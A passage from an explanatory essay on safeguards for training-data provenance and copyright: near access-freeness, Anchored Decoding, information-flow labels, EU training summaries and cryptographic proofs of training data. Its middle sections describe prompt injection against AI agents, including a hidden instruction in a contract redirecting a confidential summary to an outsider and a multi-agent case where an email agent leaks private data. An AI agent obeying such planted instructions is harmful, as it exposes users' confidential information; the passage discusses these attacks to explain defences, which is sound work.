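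Cohen also proves that the combined model can reproduce a work word for word if both half-models have the hidden lookup table from his clean-room example. The combined model's *k* depends on the prompt and can be too large to guarantee anything when the prompt contains the work's ideas. He accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

Others object that the guarantee doesn't match copyright law. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such guarantees are too strict because they limit the influence of ideas and facts, which copyright encourages people to reuse. It argues that they are also too lenient, since a model that never saw a work may have seen another that contains its expression. Cohen also recounts an objection by Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whose article on copyright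 and generative AI points out that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

The complaint about expression that arrives through another work is a complaint about laundering. Vyas and colleagues anticipated part of it. They assume that each work appears in only a few training items, and suggest grouping items by content or author so that related ones can be left out together. Grouping could catch reprints, but probably not a thorough rewrite under someone else's name. They also suggest training the safe model on a carefully licensed dataset. Cohen replies that even a licensed adaptation can contain expression from the original that the developer has no permission to copy.

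He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, nevertheless made the idea practical for large models. They pair a powerful model with a small one trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, they mix the two models' probabilities, keeping the result within a set distance of the small model's. Any unused part of this allowance carries over to later tokens, and a prompt that looks like the opening of a memorised book reduces the allowance from the start.

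In tests on 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the powerful model and the small one, while keeping nearly the original fluency and factual accuracy. With Llama 3.1 70B, it took about 10% longer. But the tests measured exact and near-exact copying, so a paraphrased chapter could have passed. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the small model's training data. If a mislabelled copy of a novel had entered that data, the small model might have helped to reproduce it.

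### Labels that follow the material

Another way to avoid relying on traces is to have software label restricted material and pass the label on to everything derived from it. If a program combines a restricted document with an open one, the result is labeled restricted. Paraphrasing doesn't remove the label, because the software assigns it based on the paraphrase's sources rather than its wording.

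Computer scientists developed this approach, called information-flow control, for military and other confidential systems. Its classical standard is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. A program satisfies noninterference if changing its restricted inputs, while keeping its unrestricted inputs the same, never changes its unrestricted outputs. Differential privacy with ε = 0 is similar in that no record can affect the probability of any result.

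Labels must also follow indirect influence. Suppose a program reads a confidential diagnosis and prints either "book an appointment" or "no action needed". Neither sentence comes from the medical file, but the choice between them reveals something about the diagnosis, so the output needs the file's label.

CaMeL, a 2025 design for AI agents, applies these ideas to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent will read. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model extracts information from untrusted documents but can't use any tools. The system tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each action.

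Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract and send the summary to a colleague, but a hidden instruction in the contract gives an outsider's address instead. The summary carries the contract's restrictions even if it repeats none of the contract's sentences, so the system can refuse to send it to the outsider. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test while completing a comparable share of tasks.

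The cost is that labels spread. Suppose 1% of the documents in a company's index are restricted, and each answer draws on a random selection:

| Documents used for each answer | Answers that inherit a restriction |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A language model is the extreme case because every training document may have affected every weight. Under strict inheritance, one restricted page in the corpus would make everything the model writes restricted, so the label would no longer help anyone decide what to use.

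Practical systems therefore let someone remove labels in approved cases, such as when a lawyer clears a summary for publication, so the protection depends on those decisions. Differential privacy could provide a principled reason to remove a label by showing that a document had little influence, but only if the developer protected that document during training.

Liang and Lu propose a narrower test for copyright that could also determine when to apply a label. Under this test, an output infringes a work only if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training corpus. They represent works as points and, in one version, let the model generate anything between existing works.

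Suppose the corpus contains works at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line. The model can generate anything from 0 to 10, but it needs the work at 10 to generate anything past 1. Someone then uses the model to generate a work at 9 and adds it to the corpus. The model can now generate anything up to 9 without the work at 10, so by this test those outputs don't infringe that work.

Liang and Lu prove that adding an output that infringed under their test always enlarges the set of outputs that infringe nothing, which is how laundering can defeat a test of dependence. Cohen's definition avoids the problem by removing a work together with everything that stems from it. In the example, removing 9 along with 10 leaves only 0 and 1, and the model again can't get past 1. But someone has to know that the work at 9 came from the one at 10, and laundering hides that information.

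They also show that if new works rarely differ much from existing ones, almost every output eventually becomes permissible as the corpus grows, because the model could have reached it another way. Their test might therefore restrict almost nothing a large model writes, whereas strict inheritance would restrict almost everything.

### Records outside the content

Labels also stop working when material leaves the system that maintains them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that this can happen between two agents that both use CaMeL, even when each follows its own rules. One agent correctly treats a document as untrusted but passes its content to an email agent without the label. The email agent's planning model treats the message, including the attacker's instruction, as a trusted request and sends private information to the attacker.

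This supports the claim that records fail at the first uncontrolled link, but the failure needn't help the evader. If a developer refuses any material without a complete record, a broken link makes the material unusable. The Common Pile takes roughly this approach. Mukherjee and Chang would apply a similar rule in court by making some developers prove a clean lineage. Under such rules, an evader has to forge a record or find a supplier who will. The rules also exclude much innocent material whose history nobody wrote down.

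#### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template divides this content into categories, including public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites and synthetic data. Under the template, providers name large datasets and major web domains but don't have to list individual works. They also identify the models that produced any synthetic data they generated or commissioned.

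Asking providers to name the teacher model is useful because an owner can then look for that model's summary and trace the material back another step. A company that distilled a rival's model would also have to admit it or publish a false statement, and the false statement might be easier to punish than the distillation.

However, each summary describes the provider's own training, not everything its suppliers' models learned. In the chemistry handbook example, the new model's summary could accurately name the commercial model that wrote the 50,000 answers without mentioning the handbook. If the developer had bought the answers as a finished dataset, it might not know that a model wrote them. Summaries also can't be used to trace content back past a model whose developer published none.

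A published summary can also be false. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers prepare more detailed documentation, but Kyrychenko and colleagues note that its account of data filtering relies on trust, and that the authorities check it only after someone reports or detects an infringement. An owner whose work has been thoroughly rewritten may never find anything to report.

#### Proofs of training data

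Cryptography could replace some of this trust. Before training, a developer can publish a hash of its dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. After training, it can prove that running the declared training program on those files produces the finished weights. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could do this without revealing the data, though proving every step of a large model's training would take an enormous amount of computation.

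Auditing takes less compute if the developer saves copies of the model during training and an auditor reruns random stretches between them. If the developer had secretly used other data in 5% of the stretches, checking 50 of them would expose it 92% of the time. If it had done so in only 0.1%, the same check would expose it about 5% of the time. A small set of very valuable examples could therefore escape a random audit, so an auditor should always check the final rounds of fine-tuning, where such examples are most useful.

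Even a perfect proof shows only that the weights came from the declared data, not that the data was clean. The developer could declare the 50,000 chemistry answers, train on them and pass every check. A proof could also show that no declared file shares a run of eight words with a publisher's archive, but rewriting the text defeats that test just as it defeats an ordinary overlap filter.

The proof still prevents a developer from later changing its account of what data it used. If a court orders the release of the training data, the hash shows whether the developer has produced the files it declared. A developer that wants to launder material must therefore do so before declaring its data, and investigators can concentrate on how it obtained those files.

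### Which users each safeguard can stop

The argument holds for safeguards that rely on traces in common facts or on records that end at an unknown supplier. It doesn't hold for differential privacy, which no later processing can undo, although a developer can decline to use it. It also applies only to capable evaders, and many people who break source-based rules aren't trying to evade anything. In the table, an honest user tries to follow the rule, a careless user takes whatever is convenient without checking, and a determined user hides the source.

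| Safeguard | Honest user | Careless user | Determined user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence labels and contract terms | Work if the labels are correct | Fail if a label is missing or the user ignores it | Fail once a third party passes on the material |
| Overlap filters | Catch accidental copies | Catch copies if someone runs the filter, but miss paraphrases | Fail after thorough rewriting |
| Membership tests | Can't prove that the user avoided a source | Can detect repeated training on a large collection | Much weaker after rewriting, though a search can recover some evidence |
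| Watermarks | Help the user exclude marked text, if a detector is available | Often survive light editing and further training | Removable from single texts, but may remain detectable across large datasets |
| Differential privacy | Limits the influence of each protected record | Gives the same limit, but not for material repeated in many records | Customers can't undo it, but a developer can train without it |
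| Near access-freeness | Makes accidental copying unlikely | Weakens if copies remain in the training data | Can fail after many prompts or if the user has the weights |
| Information-flow labels | Show which results are restricted | Block forbidden uses inside the system | Fail if the user can move material outside the system |
| Public training-data summary | Tells owners where to look | Repeats any mistakes in suppliers' records | Can be false or leave out earlier sources |
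| Proofs of training data | Confirm which files the developer used | Confirm the files but not their history | Make it hard to swap files later, but miss laundering before the declaration |
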